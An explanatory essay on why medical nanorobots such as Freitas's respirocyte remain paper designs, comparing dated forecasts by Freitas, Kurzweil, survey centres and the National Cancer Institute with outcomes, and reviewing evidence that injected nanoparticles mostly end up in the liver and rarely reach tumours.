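# Why medical nanorobots are late, and what that means for forecasts of embodied AI

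## What medical nanorobots were supposed to be

A medical nanorobot is a machine about the size of a cell or smaller, with molecular-scale parts, that would sense, decide and act inside the human body. Engineers and futurists have described such machines since the 1980s, in some cases specifying individual pumps, and around the turn of the century several expected working examples by the 2020s. No one has built one, and in April 2025 *The stealth effect from a medicinal chemist perspective*, a paper on how nanoparticles evade the immune system, described nanorobots as "still in the future".

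The idea is appealing because disease happens at the scale of cells and molecules, where a scalpel is too coarse to make repairs. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, describes the body as a collection of molecular machinery: haemoglobin picks up oxygen, molecular fibres contract muscles, molecular pumps charge nerve cells, and any of these can fail through damage or inborn defect. Drugs are small enough to act on this machinery, but they go wherever the blood carries them. A nanorobot would be able to reach the same places with at least some of a surgeon's judgement about where and how to act.

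### The scale

A millimetre is a thousand micrometres, and a micrometre is a thousand nanometres. A red blood cell is a disc about 7.8 micrometres across. Capillaries, the finest blood vessels, average 8 micrometres wide but narrow to 4 in places, where the cell has to fold in half to get through. Robert Freitas used these measurements in *Respirocytes* (2002) for the best-known nanorobot design. In *Current Status of Nanomedicine and Medical Nanorobotics* (2005), he mentions a plant virus whose shell is 28 nanometres wide. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960) that 32 atoms of an ordinary metal, side by side, span 8 nanometres, which makes one atom about a quarter of a nanometre wide.

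These sizes are hard to picture, so the last column of the table enlarges everything four million times, which makes an atom a millimetre wide.

| Object | Actual width | Width if an atom were 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Metal atom | 0.25 nanometres | 1 millimetre |
| Small virus | 28 nanometres | 11 centimetres |
| Nanoparticle drug | 10 to 200 nanometres | 4 to 80 centimetres |
| Respirocyte (a nanorobot design) | 1 micrometre | 4 metres |
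| Red blood cell | 7.8 micrometres | 31 metres |
| Magnetic microrobot of 2005 | 200 micrometres | 800 metres |

### Three things with one name

Newspapers, companies and a fair number of scientists call three of the objects in that table nanorobots, though the nanoparticle drug, the respirocyte and the magnetic microrobot have little in common beyond being small.

The forecasts were about machines made of diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like carbon structure with every atom in a chosen place. *Nanotechnology, Nanomedicine and Nanosurgery* (Freitas, 2005) describes these machines as having their own sensors, motors, manipulators, power supplies and computers. Building one would require mechanosynthesis, which means using a precisely guided tool to press individual atoms or small molecules into position. Diamondoid nanorobots exist as drawings, calculations and computer simulations.

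A microrobot is cruder than the proposed nanorobots, but working examples have been built. It measures from about a micrometre to a few millimetres across and moves through the body without a tether, and the equipment that powers and controls it is usually outside the patient. In 2002 a group at Tohoku University in Japan developed tiny magnetic screws that spin in a magnetic field and might one day swim along veins. In 2005 Brad Nelson's team in Zurich reported a device that could be injected through a syringe, and used magnetic fields to drive it through a watery maze. It was about 200 micrometres long, some 200 times the diameter of a respirocyte, and too large to enter a capillary. *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides current devices into those driven from outside by magnetic fields, ultrasound, electricity or light and those that propel themselves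 using a chemical in their surroundings. It dates the first use in a living animal to 2015, when zinc "microrockets" propelled themselves in the stomachs of mice.

Nanoparticle drugs are medicines carried in particles roughly 10 to 200 nanometres across, with no motor, computer or steering. Naomi Halas and Jennifer West at Rice University in Texas developed an early example, the nanoshell, which is a gold-coated ball of silica embedded in a gel that holds a drug. The particles circulate until they gather near a tumour. A doctor then shines an infrared laser on the spot, which heats the gold and melts the gel, releasing the drug. The chemist and the doctor make every decision in this process.

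The shared name causes confusion, even in technical writing. *Advances of medical nanorobots for future cancer treatments*, a 2023 review, lists the respirocyte among "typical examples of medical nanorobots" and describes its power source in the present tense, although the respirocyte exists only as a design. A reader who then sees a report of magnetic swimmers in mice could easily conclude that the swimmers were developed from the respirocyte.

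In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon at a console moves instruments on mechanical arms that stand outside the patient. The press sometimes calls these systems "microrobotic" because the instruments are small or the movements fine, but the robot never enters the body as a free-moving machine, so the success of these systems is not evidence that nanorobots have arrived.

### From Feynman's lecture to Freitas's designs

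Feynman's lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959 was mostly about printing, computers and microscopes. The medical part takes up a few sentences, and Feynman credits it to his friend Albert Hibbs, who thought it would be interesting "if you could swallow the surgeon". The mechanical surgeon would travel through a blood vessel to the heart, find the faulty valve and cut it out with a little knife. To build it, Feynman suggested that a machinist make a pair of remote-controlled hands at a quarter of normal size, use them to make another pair a quarter as large, and keep going, stopping at each size to improve the precision of the tools. He called this a very long and very difficult programme. He saw no law of physics against placing atoms one at a time.

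The lecture's influence is debatable. Like many engineers, Ju and colleagues name it as an inspiration for their field. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether it changed what scientists did or whether later writers credited it with that influence in hindsight.

The public probably got its picture of medical nanorobots from film. In *Fantastic Voyage* (1966), the military shrinks a submarine and its crew to the size of a microbe and injects them into an injured scientist. The crew has an hour to remove a blood clot from his brain. Because the people on board do the sensing and deciding, the film avoids the engineering problem of building a computer and hands at that scale.

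In 1981, while a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, K. Eric Drexler published a paper suggesting that engineers might build devices out of biological parts to inspect and repair living cells. In *Cell Repair Machines II* (1985), he based his case on things that biology already does. Organelles, the working parts of a cell, move about inside it, so molecular machinery can travel there. Biologists push needles into cells and operate on chromosomes, and the cells sometimes survive, so an intruder need not be fatal. Molecular structures can come apart and go back together. Drexler argued that, with a computer to direct the work, nothing essential would be missing. This is a good argument that molecular machines can work inside cells, since cells are full of them, but it doesn't settle whether people can make such machines, and make them out of diamond.

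Drexler's *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide readership in 1986. Its central concept is the assembler, a machine that builds things by placing atoms and molecules according to instructions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's description of a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside for making copies of itself. An assembler of a million atoms might have ten thousand moving parts. Assemblers were supposed to build medical nanorobots, which therefore depended from the beginning on a manufacturing technology that did not exist.

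Drexler described the parts and principles, and in 1992 he published the calculations behind them in a technical book, *Nanosystems*. Freitas, who worked at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California, combined the parts into complete medical devices on paper. He designed the respirocyte in 1995 and 1996 and published it in 1998. By his account, it was the first medical nanorobot design to appear in a mainstream peer-reviewed medical journal. He later designed the microbivore, an artificial white blood cell that would catch bacteria, mince them and digest them with enzymes.

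### The respirocyte

The respirocyte is a proposed artificial red blood cell, a hollow diamondoid sphere one micrometre across and made of about 18 billion atoms. It would carry oxygen from the lungs to the tissues and carbon dioxide back. Freitas chose it as a relatively simple case, since the bloodstream would move the device around the body and it would not have to find a tumour or cut anything.

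Freitas explains why the device has to be more complicated than the obvious design, a microscopic tank of compressed oxygen that leaks slowly. A cubic centimetre of such tanks would run out in two minutes if the patient had no red cells to help. The tanks would also remove no carbon dioxide, which forms an acid in water, so the blood would soon become dangerously acidic. A useful device therefore has to load oxygen and unload carbon dioxide in the lungs, then do the reverse in the tissues, repeatedly. This makes it a robot rather than a tank, because it needs pumps, a source of power, and some way of detecting where it is.

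The pumps were designed by Drexler, who called them sorting rotors. Each is a disc about 14 nanometres across with pockets around its rim, and each pocket fits one kind of molecule. A pocket facing the blood picks up, say, an oxygen molecule. The disc turns until the pocket faces the inside, and a rod pushes the molecule out into the tank. Turning the disc the other way empties the tank. Separate tanks hold oxygen, carbon dioxide and ballast water, with the gases at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. A full respirocyte holds about 1.5 billion oxygen molecules and can release all of them, whereas a red cell releases only about a quarter of its load, or some 270 million molecules, on an ordinary circuit of the body. One respirocyte would therefore deliver as much oxygen as five or six red cells, each far larger than it is.

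Twelve pumping stations around the equator of the sphere would each have a tiny engine that combines glucose from the blood with oxygen from the tank, and any one of them could power the whole device. Sensors on the surface would measure the gases outside, and an onboard computer would use the readings to switch the rotors between loading and unloading. Freitas puts the computing requirement at 10,000 bits a second, about a fiftieth of what a 1976 Apple II could manage. The doctor would change the program by sending pulses of sound through the patient's body.

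Freitas based the sphere's size on two constraints. It has to be small enough to pass through the narrowest capillaries, but a smaller sphere needs more wall material for each unit of gas it holds. An injection of about 5.6 cubic centimetres, half respirocytes and half water, would match the working capacity of all the red cells in the body. A litre would let a person at rest hold their breath for 3.8 hours. Removing the devices would involve signalling them to adjust their ballast until they float in the blood plasma, spinning the blood in a centrifuge so that the ordinary cells settle out, and filtering what remains.

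All of these figures were calculated for parts that nobody had made. Freitas wrote in his 2005 review that such studies were meant only to check whether the basic idea might be feasible and where its limits lay, not to produce an engineering design. He described medical nanorobotics as a whole as still "largely at the concept feasibility stage". He worked through the respirocyte in careful detail, but that detail doesn't indicate how close it was to being built.

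### Stages, slips and bottlenecks

A new medical device passes through five development stages on its way to patients:

1. Paper design: calculations or simulations suggest that it could work.
2. Working device: someone has built it, and it does its job on a laboratory bench.
3. Animal test: it does its job in a living animal.
4. Human trial: doctors test it in people under an approved protocol.
5. Routine use: doctors use it outside trials, as they would any other treatment.

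Freitas described a longer path that starts with scaling studies and simulations of components and whole systems, then moves to making and testing parts, building prototypes, mass manufacture and finally clinical trials. The five stages condense this path. Their advantage is that an outsider can usually tell whether someone has reached each one.

A forecast that "nanorobots will be here" by some year can't be judged right or wrong, because it doesn't specify a stage of development. Even Freitas, a careful author, shifted between stages in his two 2005 articles. One discussed when engineers could design and construct complete nanorobots, which means a working device. The other discussed when nanorobots might join the tools of medicine, which means routine use and would normally come after years of trials. The kind of machine matters as much as the stage. Microrobots reached animal testing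 in 2015 and nanoparticle drugs are in routine use, but the respirocyte is still a paper design.

Once a forecast names both a machine and a stage, we can measure its error in years. This error, the slip, is the time between the date predicted for the stage and the date someone reached it, or the present if no one has. For example, if a forecaster in 2000 expected a human trial by 2015 and none has begun by the end of 2026, the slip is eleven years so far and will grow until a trial starts.

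To explain why a technology is late, we have to find the bottleneck, the step that largely determines the total time. An obstacle can be hard, expensive and well known without being the bottleneck. For example, if a device takes two years to design and then ten years to test, designing it instantly would save only two of the twelve years.

The same reasoning applies to machines of ordinary size. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a robotic arm or a humanoid robot. The term covers a system that does a repair with a spanner, but not a program that only writes the repair manual.

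Forecasts for embodied AI, and for fast AI-driven change in factories, hospitals and the wider economy, also depend on things that must be built, tested and paid for. Whether the delay in medical nanorobots is a reason to lengthen those forecasts depends on which obstacle mainly caused it. Slow testing, scarce money or the difficulty of turning a design into a working machine may matter a good deal for a warehouse robot too, but a problem peculiar to building with single atoms would have little bearing on one.

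## The forecasts and how their dates were reached

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted that biologists would use "assembler-built nanomachines to probe and modify living cells", but he didn't say when. The Weizmann Institute's *Roaming a molecular-scale kingdom, nanotechologies may change the face of health care* opens with that sentence. Forecasts with dates came later, most of them between about 2001 and 2009, and a large share of the predicted dates fell in the 2020s.

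### Freitas and Kurzweil

In his 2005 review, Freitas divided the next two decades into three periods. For the first five years, medicine would use nanoscale materials and simple devices that manufacturers could already produce. Engineered microbes would follow within five to ten years. Then, "perhaps 10–20 years from today", the first nanorobots "may join the medical armamentarium", which puts routine use between 2015 and 2025. In his surgery article of the same year, he expected engineers to design and build complete diamondoid nanorobots "perhaps in the 2020s".

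That November an interviewer asked him whether desktop molecular manufacturing could be a reality by 2020. He replied that he "would not be surprised" if fabrication of medical nanorobots arrived in the 2020s (Olson and Freitas, 2005, *Interview with Robert A. Freitas Jr. Part 1*). He was much firmer about the first step, a laboratory demonstration of mechanosynthesis with diamond, saying "I'd be shocked if it was longer than 10 years". Three years later he told readers of a health magazine that nanorobots could begin to appear in clinical treatment "as early as the 2020s" (Freitas, in *Nanotechnology and Radically Extended Life Span*).

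The 2005 statements are hard to reconcile. If engineers build the first nanorobot no earlier than 2020 and doctors are using nanorobots by 2025, that leaves at most five years for animal tests, human trials, approval and mass production.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, set his own dates for Freitas's designs. In *Human Body Version 2.0*, Kurzweil (2003) described blood-cell-sized robots that would carry nutrients into the body from a special belt or undershirt, and expected the technology to be "reasonably mature by the 2020s". Discussing his next book with IT World Canada, he said nanobots were "about 20 years away". In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the nanotechnology revolution "will achieve maturity in the 2020s". Kurzweil (2006) gave his earliest date for a named device, calling Freitas's artificial red and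 white blood cells "circa 2020 scenarios".

By 2009 Kurzweil was giving longer periods. In an interview covered by ABC News' *Nanotech Could Make Humans Immortal by 2040, Futurist Says* (2009), he expected microscopic machines to wipe out most disease in 30 or 40 years. Medicinsk Museion's *Nanotech, health and longevity* quotes him more fully, including a nearer forecast of "widespread use in 20 years" for devices that would do certain jobs in the body. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he places medical nanorobots in the 2030s.

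### Surveys and agencies

The most systematic forecast came from a survey of 139 experts from 30 countries, which Aharon Hauptman and Yair Sharan conducted at a forecasting centre at Tel Aviv University for a European research network. According to Nanowerk's *Survey results* (2006), the experts assessed 20 possible developments in nanobiotechnology over a 25-year period and estimated when each would happen. The centre presented the results in December 2005.

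Second-hand accounts disagree about the date for nanomachines. The Foresight Institute's *Time estimates for nano developments 2008-2021* gives a median of 2021 for "nanomachines inside the body". *The Future of Nanobiotech Predicted* (Quadraginta, 2006), posted on the technology news site Slashdot, gives 2025 for their use in diagnosis and therapy. For laboratory-grown human organs, the Foresight Institute gives 2018 and Quadraginta gives 2020. All of Quadraginta's years end in 0 or 5, so the later dates may be the earlier ones rounded up to the end of a five-year period.

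Neither account defines a nanomachine. One expert may have been thinking of a drug-releasing particle and another of a respirocyte, but their answers would have gone into the same median. Nanomachines were also not on the survey's list of high-priority topics, which included laboratories on a chip, self-assembling materials and sensors for single molecules.

The same centre had been more optimistic a few years earlier. In Hayadan's *The first nanorobots are expected to appear*, an article from the early 2000s, Hauptman reported a study for Israel's science ministry that forecast the first practical nanobots for the beginning of the next decade, meaning soon after 2010. Other forecasts of the period were more modest. Burgermeister's *Swiss nanotech predictions* reported that seventy experts consulted for the Swiss government expected nanotechnology to make diagnosis quicker and more accurate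 from 2010.

Mihail Roco, a senior adviser at the US National Science Foundation, described four generations of nanotechnology: passive nanostructures, active nanostructures, systems of nanoscale parts, and molecular nanosystems, in which single molecules work as devices. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle quote him on the fourth generation in *What is a Nanofactory?*, the web page of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network they founded to develop diamondoid manufacturing. In *Scientific American* in August 2006, Roco expected molecular nanosystems "after 2015-2020", with medical uses that "might be as ambitious as" new gene therapies and anti-ageing treatments. Two months later he told an interviewer that advanced applications such as artificial organs or nanorobotic systems would "probably take 10-30 years to develop", which would mean between 2016 and 2036.

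The boldest deadline came from Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon and director of the US National Cancer Institute, who in 2003 set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He wasn't forecasting nanorobots, but the institute soon made nanotechnology part of its effort to meet the goal. Its *Cancer Nanotechnology Plan* (2004) set milestones for the next five years. One was an imaging agent that could reveal fewer than 100,000 aggressive tumour cells, when scans then needed about a billion. The institute expected to complete human trials of such an agent and apply for approval within those five years.

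Von Eschenbach's descriptions of the goal varied. In May 2003 he told The Cancer Letter that it was "not a pipe dream" (*Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program*, 2003). In August he wrote in the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003) that it "is not a promise". One senator took the date seriously enough to ask what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner, a question von Eschenbach answers in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*.

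Harold Varmus, a later director of the institute, told Big Think that the goal was "a claim that just has no reality". In MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), von Eschenbach still believed in the idea but faulted how he had launched it. He said he had meant control of cancer and had never used the word "cure".

### Forecast against outcome

The table compares the main dated forecasts with the situation in late 2026. Where a forecaster gave a range of years, the slip is measured from the last year in the range.

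| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | Target date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv centre, early 2000s (Hayadan) | First practical nanobots (working device) | Soon after 2010 | Not built; slip of about 15 years |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Mature nutrient-carrying nanobots (routine use) | 2020s | Not built; three years left |
| National Cancer Institute, 2003 | No suffering or death from cancer (a health outcome) | 2015 | Missed; slip of 11 years |
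| Freitas, 2005 review | First nanorobots in medicine (routine use) | 2015 to 2025 | Paper design; slip of 1 year |
| Olson and Freitas, 2005 | Diamond mechanosynthesis in a laboratory (a step before any device) | 2010 to 2015 | Still a stated goal of Freitas's network; slip of 11 years |
| Olson and Freitas, 2005 | Fabrication of nanorobots (working device) | 2020s | Not built; three years left |
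| Tel Aviv survey, 2005 (Foresight Institute, Quadraginta) | Nanomachines in the body (stage unclear) | 2021 or 2025 | No nanorobots; microrobots mostly in animal tests; slip of 5 years or 1 |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | Artificial blood cells (stage unclear) | About 2020 | Paper design; slip of about 6 years |
| Roco, October 2006 (Nanofactory Collaboration) | Nanorobotic systems (working device) | 2016 to 2036 | Not built; ten years left |
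| Kurzweil, 2009 (Medicinsk Museion) | Widespread use of devices in the body (routine use) | About 2029 | Not reached; about three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2024 book | Medical nanorobots (routine use) | 2030s | Not yet due |

Several forecasts gave "the 2020s" as their date, so they cannot be counted as late until the end of 2029. For Kurzweil's 2003 forecast to come true, a machine that now exists only as a design would have to pass through four development stages in three years. Microrobots are further along, but in 2025 Ju and colleagues were still discussing how to scale up production and satisfy regulators.

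### Extending a computing trend to matter

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He starts with computers, estimating that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty. He regards technology as an evolutionary process and holds that all such processes grow exponentially. He argues that people underestimate this growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

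He accepts that no one can tell which company or design will succeed, but says the overall trend is smooth, just as a gas behaves predictably even though the path of any one molecule is unpredictable. To extend the argument from chips to nanorobots, he also claims that "everything of importance will be comprised essentially of information technology". If so, medicine and manufacturing should speed up as computing has.

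His best evidence is gene sequencing. Scientists took 14 years to sequence HIV and 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. In Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), he recalls that completing the human genome project also seemed remote in 1990 to anyone who assumed linear progress. These examples are fair and show that exponential progress can happen outside computer chips. But sequencing was already a working process in 1990, a single operation repeated billions of times, and laboratories could measure its cost and reduce it.

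Nanorobots had no such record to extend, because by 2005 nobody had built a diamondoid machine part by mechanosynthesis. The nearest achievement was mechanosynthesis with silicon atoms, in 2003. Freitas wrote that carbon atoms "should not be far behind", which was a hunch about chemistry rather than an extrapolation from a trend.

In 2006 Kurzweil applied the method directly to devices in the body. He pointed out that brain implants for Parkinson's disease could already download new software, and argued that with computing getting cheaper and components shrinking, it was "conservative to expect" sophisticated devices by the 2020s. But the respirocyte needed little computing power. The missing parts were molecular pumps and the engines to drive them. Smaller transistors might help fit a processor inside the sphere, but the methods that make them don't produce diamond pumps.

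Kurzweil also cited a capsule with pores seven nanometres wide that had cured diabetes in rats. The pores let insulin out and keep antibodies away from the living pancreatic cells inside. He admitted, "I would not call them nanobots quite yet", but still offered such capsules as a sign that nanobots were close. Since the cells make the insulin and the capsule only contains them, its success is good evidence of progress in containers, not in nanobots.

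Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "predicting specific projects is indeed not feasible", and Freitas's artificial blood cell, the respirocyte, is a specific project. So even if the law of accelerating returns were sound for technology as a whole, it could not have supplied the date Kurzweil gave for the respirocyte.

The blogger at Medicinsk Museion, a medical museum in Copenhagen, noticed that forecasts about health and longevity tended to come from the computer world, while doctors rarely made them. Von Eschenbach was an exception, but he reasoned much as Kurzweil did. In an interview transcribed in Miller's *2015* (2003), von Eschenbach compares cancer knowledge to a penny that doubles every day and is worth 64 cents after a week and more than $5 million after thirty days. His evidence was the number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 by 1971 to almost 1.5 million.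 That is about one doubling every nine years, and at the same rate the number would have been about two and a half times as large by 2015. The number of papers measures how much researchers have written, and deaths need not fall as it grows.

### Treating a design as nearly a product

Freitas's calculations impressed Kurzweil, who wrote in 2003 that "we already have the conceptual knowledge" to improve greatly on natural blood. In the same sentence he conceded that replacing it would need "a lengthy process of development, refinement, and regulatory approval". He didn't say how long that process would take, so readers can't tell whether his forecast of the 2020s allows for it.

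Freitas was more careful about the distinction. In 2008 he told his magazine readers that medical nanorobots were "just theory". But he told his interviewer that once a laboratory could build diamondoid gears and bearings, nanorobotics would "move very rapidly from that point", because the benefits were so large and "legions of graduate students" would join in. He and Merkle had already drafted a flowchart of about 100 boxes that led from the technology of 2005 to simple nanorobots.

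A flowchart can put the steps in the right order without showing how long each will take. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four capabilities that a factory for nanorobots would need: placing atoms, assembling the resulting parts, doing both on millions of production lines at once, and designing the machines. It had concentrated on placing atoms. Freitas estimated that one dose of microbivores, his artificial white cells, would contain about 100 billion devices, each with billions of atoms. The demonstration he expected by 2015 would have been a real achievement, but most of the work would have remained.

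Von Eschenbach made a similar leap from knowledge to treatment. By his account in MedPage Today, he invited his critics, including several Nobel laureates, to a day-long meeting and compared cancer to a Boeing 747 flying to Paris. He told them that scientists might take forever to explain how the plane found its runway, but he was asking only how to stop it from landing, which his five-year-old grandson could do with a few tools and 48 hours. He recalled that David Baltimore, who had called the goal dangerous and irresponsible, conceded that von Eschenbach might be right. The comparison leaves out the hard part of medicine, because the plane doesn't have to work afterward, whereas a cancer treatment has to stop the disease and spare the patient.

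### Counting on money and effort

Some of the dates were conditional. When Freitas gave five to ten years for diamond mechanosynthesis, he added that "it depends on how fast we're able to push it forward". His forecast of clinical use in the 2020s began with the words "With diligent effort". The Nanofactory Collaboration's projection assumed ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year for the next five years. The group valued the time and equipment that participants actually gave at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010.

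Those sums are small beside the $849 million that the US government spent on nanotechnology research in 2004, a figure Freitas cites. People disagree about whether a few million more would have produced a nanorobot. Either way, the forecast's condition was never met, so strictly speaking the missed date doesn't refute it.

Readers could easily overlook the condition, though. The summary box in Freitas's magazine article gives the 2020s date but omits "diligent effort". The magazine's publisher, the Life Extension Foundation, had helped to pay for his research, and he wrote in the article that he was preparing a proposal to raise more money. An author seeking money has little reason to choose a distant date, though the forecast may still have been sincere.

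In the 2004 plan, the cancer institute's staff justified the five-year period partly by recent scientific advances and partly by "the urgency of meeting" the 2015 goal. They also acknowledged that regulators had no clear route for approving nanoscale devices, and that companies feared every new use of a particle would require a full set of tests. They noted "a marked lack of data" on how such devices behave in the body, and little research under way to supply it. The goal left them five years, and their list of obstacles gave no reason to think that would be enough.

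### Who hedged, and how the dates moved

Nearly everyone hedged, some more usefully than others. Roco showed how uncertain he was by giving a range of 10 to 30 years. Freitas's "would not be surprised" is harder to score, because it could mean a chance of one in five or four in five. He made a firmer commitment when he used the word "shocked", and there he appears to have been wrong. Explicit odds appeared only with forecasting websites. On Metaculus' *When will the first medical treatment based on nanorobots happen?* (2023), the median forecast in late 2024 was June 2034, with a 29% chance of a date after 2040. Only ten people had taken part, so the forecast deserves little weight.

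People joke that late technologies are always twenty years away, and Kurzweil's early forecasts for nanobots fit that pattern. He put them about twenty years off when promoting his 2004 book, and in 2009 he put their widespread use twenty years off. Between 2009 and 2024, his target moved from about 2029 to the 2030s, a delay of at most ten years over a fifteen-year period. The Tel Aviv centre's dates slipped by more than the time that passed, from soon after 2010 to 2021 or 2025 within about five years, although the later study had more respondents and may have covered a different kind of machine.

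Freitas's earliest date for use in patients moved from 2015 in his 2005 review to 2020 in 2008. On his network's web page, last modified on 2 December 2026, the forecast for complex diamondoid nanorobots is still "perhaps by the 2020s".

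## Drug-carrying nanoparticles and the body's defences

While forecasters were setting dates for nanorobots, drug companies were selling medicines carried in particles about a tenth as wide as a respirocyte, Freitas's artificial red cell. US regulators approved one of them, Doxil, in 1995, the year Freitas began designing the respirocyte. In Doxil, an older chemotherapy drug called doxorubicin is enclosed in liposomes, hollow spheres of fatty molecules. Doxil is the first approved product listed in *Nanomedicine in cancer therapy*. The next landmarks came much later. In *Harnessing the endosomal escape compartment as a strategy to enhance RNA delivery*, Bourguignon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) highlight patisiran, a gene-silencing drug that US regulators approved in 2018, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Both use lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat with RNA inside.

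The number of approved products depends on what counts as a nanoparticle. In cancer, which attracted much of the research, the total was still below twenty in the years after 2016. A broader count includes products that few people would call nanotechnology. Iminova, Berganayeva and colleagues (2026), in *From PEGylation to Next-Generation Polymers*, refer to at least 21 marketed drugs containing polyethylene glycol, the polymer that coats Doxil, but many of those are single proteins with the polymer attached. PLGA, a common biodegradable polymer, has been heavily studied, but according to the 2026 review *Nanoparticle Platforms in Cancer Immunotherapy*, no nanoparticle medicine made of it is on the market because of problems in scaling up production.

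These particles are simple, but they are the best guide to what a smaller or more sophisticated device would encounter in the bloodstream, because researchers have spent decades injecting them into animals and measuring where they end up.

### From the needle to the liver

When a particle enters a vein, proteins in the blood stick to it and soon form a coat called a corona. Cells then touch these proteins rather than the surface the chemist designed. Some of the proteins also mark bacteria for destruction. The coat doesn't remove particles by itself, but it affects which cells take them up.

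The usual defence is polyethylene glycol, or PEG, a polymer whose water-loving chains extend from the particle's surface and keep many proteins away. It works less well than chemists hoped. Iminova and colleagues cite studies in which up to 72% of people had antibodies against PEG, probably because it is a common ingredient in consumer products. In one experiment, animals received weekly injections of PEG-coated particles carrying RNA for a light-producing protein, and by the fourth injection the liver was producing 91% less of the protein. With a different polymer, the drop was 67%. A coating that keeps immune cells from taking in a particle also tends to keep the target cells from doing so.

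Most particles never get that far. Macrophages are immune cells that swallow debris and microbes. Those in the liver's blood channels are called Kupffer cells, and others in the spleen do similar work. *Effect of removing Kupffer cells on nanoparticle tumor delivery* reports that the liver takes up to 70% of the injected material.

*The dose threshold for nanoparticle tumour delivery* (Ouyang 2020) is the most informative study of this step. The Toronto team injected mice with between 50 billion and 50 trillion PEG-coated gold spheres, each 50 nanometres across. Half the particles left the blood within 2 minutes at the lowest dose, but this took 8 hours at the highest. Clearance began to slow at about 1 trillion particles. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since a macrophage in a dish took up about 100,000 particles in a day and a mouse has around 10 million Kupffer cells.

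To find out whether the macrophages were full or unable to keep up, the team gave some mice 0.2 trillion particles carrying one dye, and gave others the same dose plus 12 trillion particles carrying a second dye. In the second group, the Kupffer cells took up the first dye more slowly but kept taking up the second for the whole hour of filming, so they still had room. Electron microscope images showed particles crowded along the membranes of the compartments that had taken them in, which suggests that the cells were running out of places for particles to bind. Splitting a large dose into several small ones removed the benefit, as expected if the limit is how fast the cells can take up particles.

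Across a wider range of doses and particle sizes, the share reaching a tumour rose from 0.03% to 12%, but the doses were enormous. Fifty trillion of the 50-nanometre gold spheres weigh about 60 milligrams, or 0.3% of the weight of a 20-gram mouse. The same proportion for a 70-kilogram person would be over 200 grams of gold. Liposomes are much lighter, and Ouyang found that exceeding the threshold also made Doxil more effective in mice.

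Removing the liver's macrophages altogether doesn't solve the problem either. In the Kupffer cell study, doing so kept particles in the blood for longer and raised delivery to tumours by up to 150 times, but still only 2% of the particles arrived.

### Getting into a tumour

For decades, the standard explanation of how particles enter tumours was the enhanced permeability and retention effect. Tumours grow blood vessels quickly and badly, leaving gaps of up to 2,000 nanometres between the cells that line the vessels. Particles were thought to leak through these gaps and stay in the tumour because tumours drain poorly. On this account, a designer mainly had to make particles smaller than the gaps and keep them circulating in the blood.

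Sindhwani, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *The entry of nanoparticles into solid tumours*, concluded that few particles enter through the gaps in the vessel walls. Using four mouse models, three types of human tumour, two imaging methods and computer simulation, they found that up to 97% of the particles that enter a tumour pass through the lining cells, which take them in on one side and release them on the other. If that is right, entry depends on a biological process that nobody had been designing particles for. It would also explain why tumours take up so few particles despite the large holes in their vessels.

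*Analysis of nanoparticle delivery to tumours* (Wilhelm, Tavares and colleagues, 2016) made it widely known how little of an injected dose reaches a solid tumour. The team surveyed 117 papers from ten years of research and found a median of 0.7%. A few good results pulled the mean up to 1.48%. U of T Engineering, their faculty's news service, reported that the figure had not changed over the decade. Particles carrying a molecule that binds to cancer cells, a strategy known as active targeting, did only modestly better, with a median of 0.9% against 0.6% for particles without one. The team proposed a 30-year research plan, much longer than the five years the National Cancer Institute had allowed itself in 2004.

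Later measurements were close to the same number. Cheng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Analysis of Nanoparticle Delivery to Tumors Using a Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling*, fitted 376 data sets to a model that treats the organs as compartments joined by blood flow, and found a median of 0.76%. *Extracellular Vesicles as Nanoparticle Delivery Vectors in Cancer Therapy* (2026) notes that particles developed after 2016 brought no significant improvement. *Gold nanoparticle delivery to solid tumors* (2022) reports an average of 0.70% over 94 measurements, using injected gold particles of several sizes. The study also looked for tumour features that predicted good or bad delivery and found none that applied generally.

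Critics have mostly attacked what the figure measures. Physics Today's *Doubt is cast on a mechanism of cancer nanomedicine* summarises three of their points: some materials do much better than the median, 0.7% of a dose may be enough to treat a tumour, and the amount of material in a tumour may be a poor guide to whether the drug works. *Approaches to Improve Macromolecule and Nanoparticle Accumulation in the Tumor Microenvironment* describes a more technical objection from Price and colleagues, who reanalysed Wilhelm's data. Pharmacologists usually judge delivery by exposure, which is the drug's concentration added up over time. In the reanalysis, the tumours' exposure was 76% of the blood's, which looks about a hundred times better than 0.7%.

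The two numbers are compatible. Suppose a 20-gram mouse has a tumour weighing 0.2 grams, or 1% of its body. If the particles spread evenly through the animal, 1% of them would end up in the tumour. A tumour that receives 0.7% therefore isn't necessarily short of the drug, but the result suggests that the particles have hardly been targeted at all, and targeting was their main selling point.

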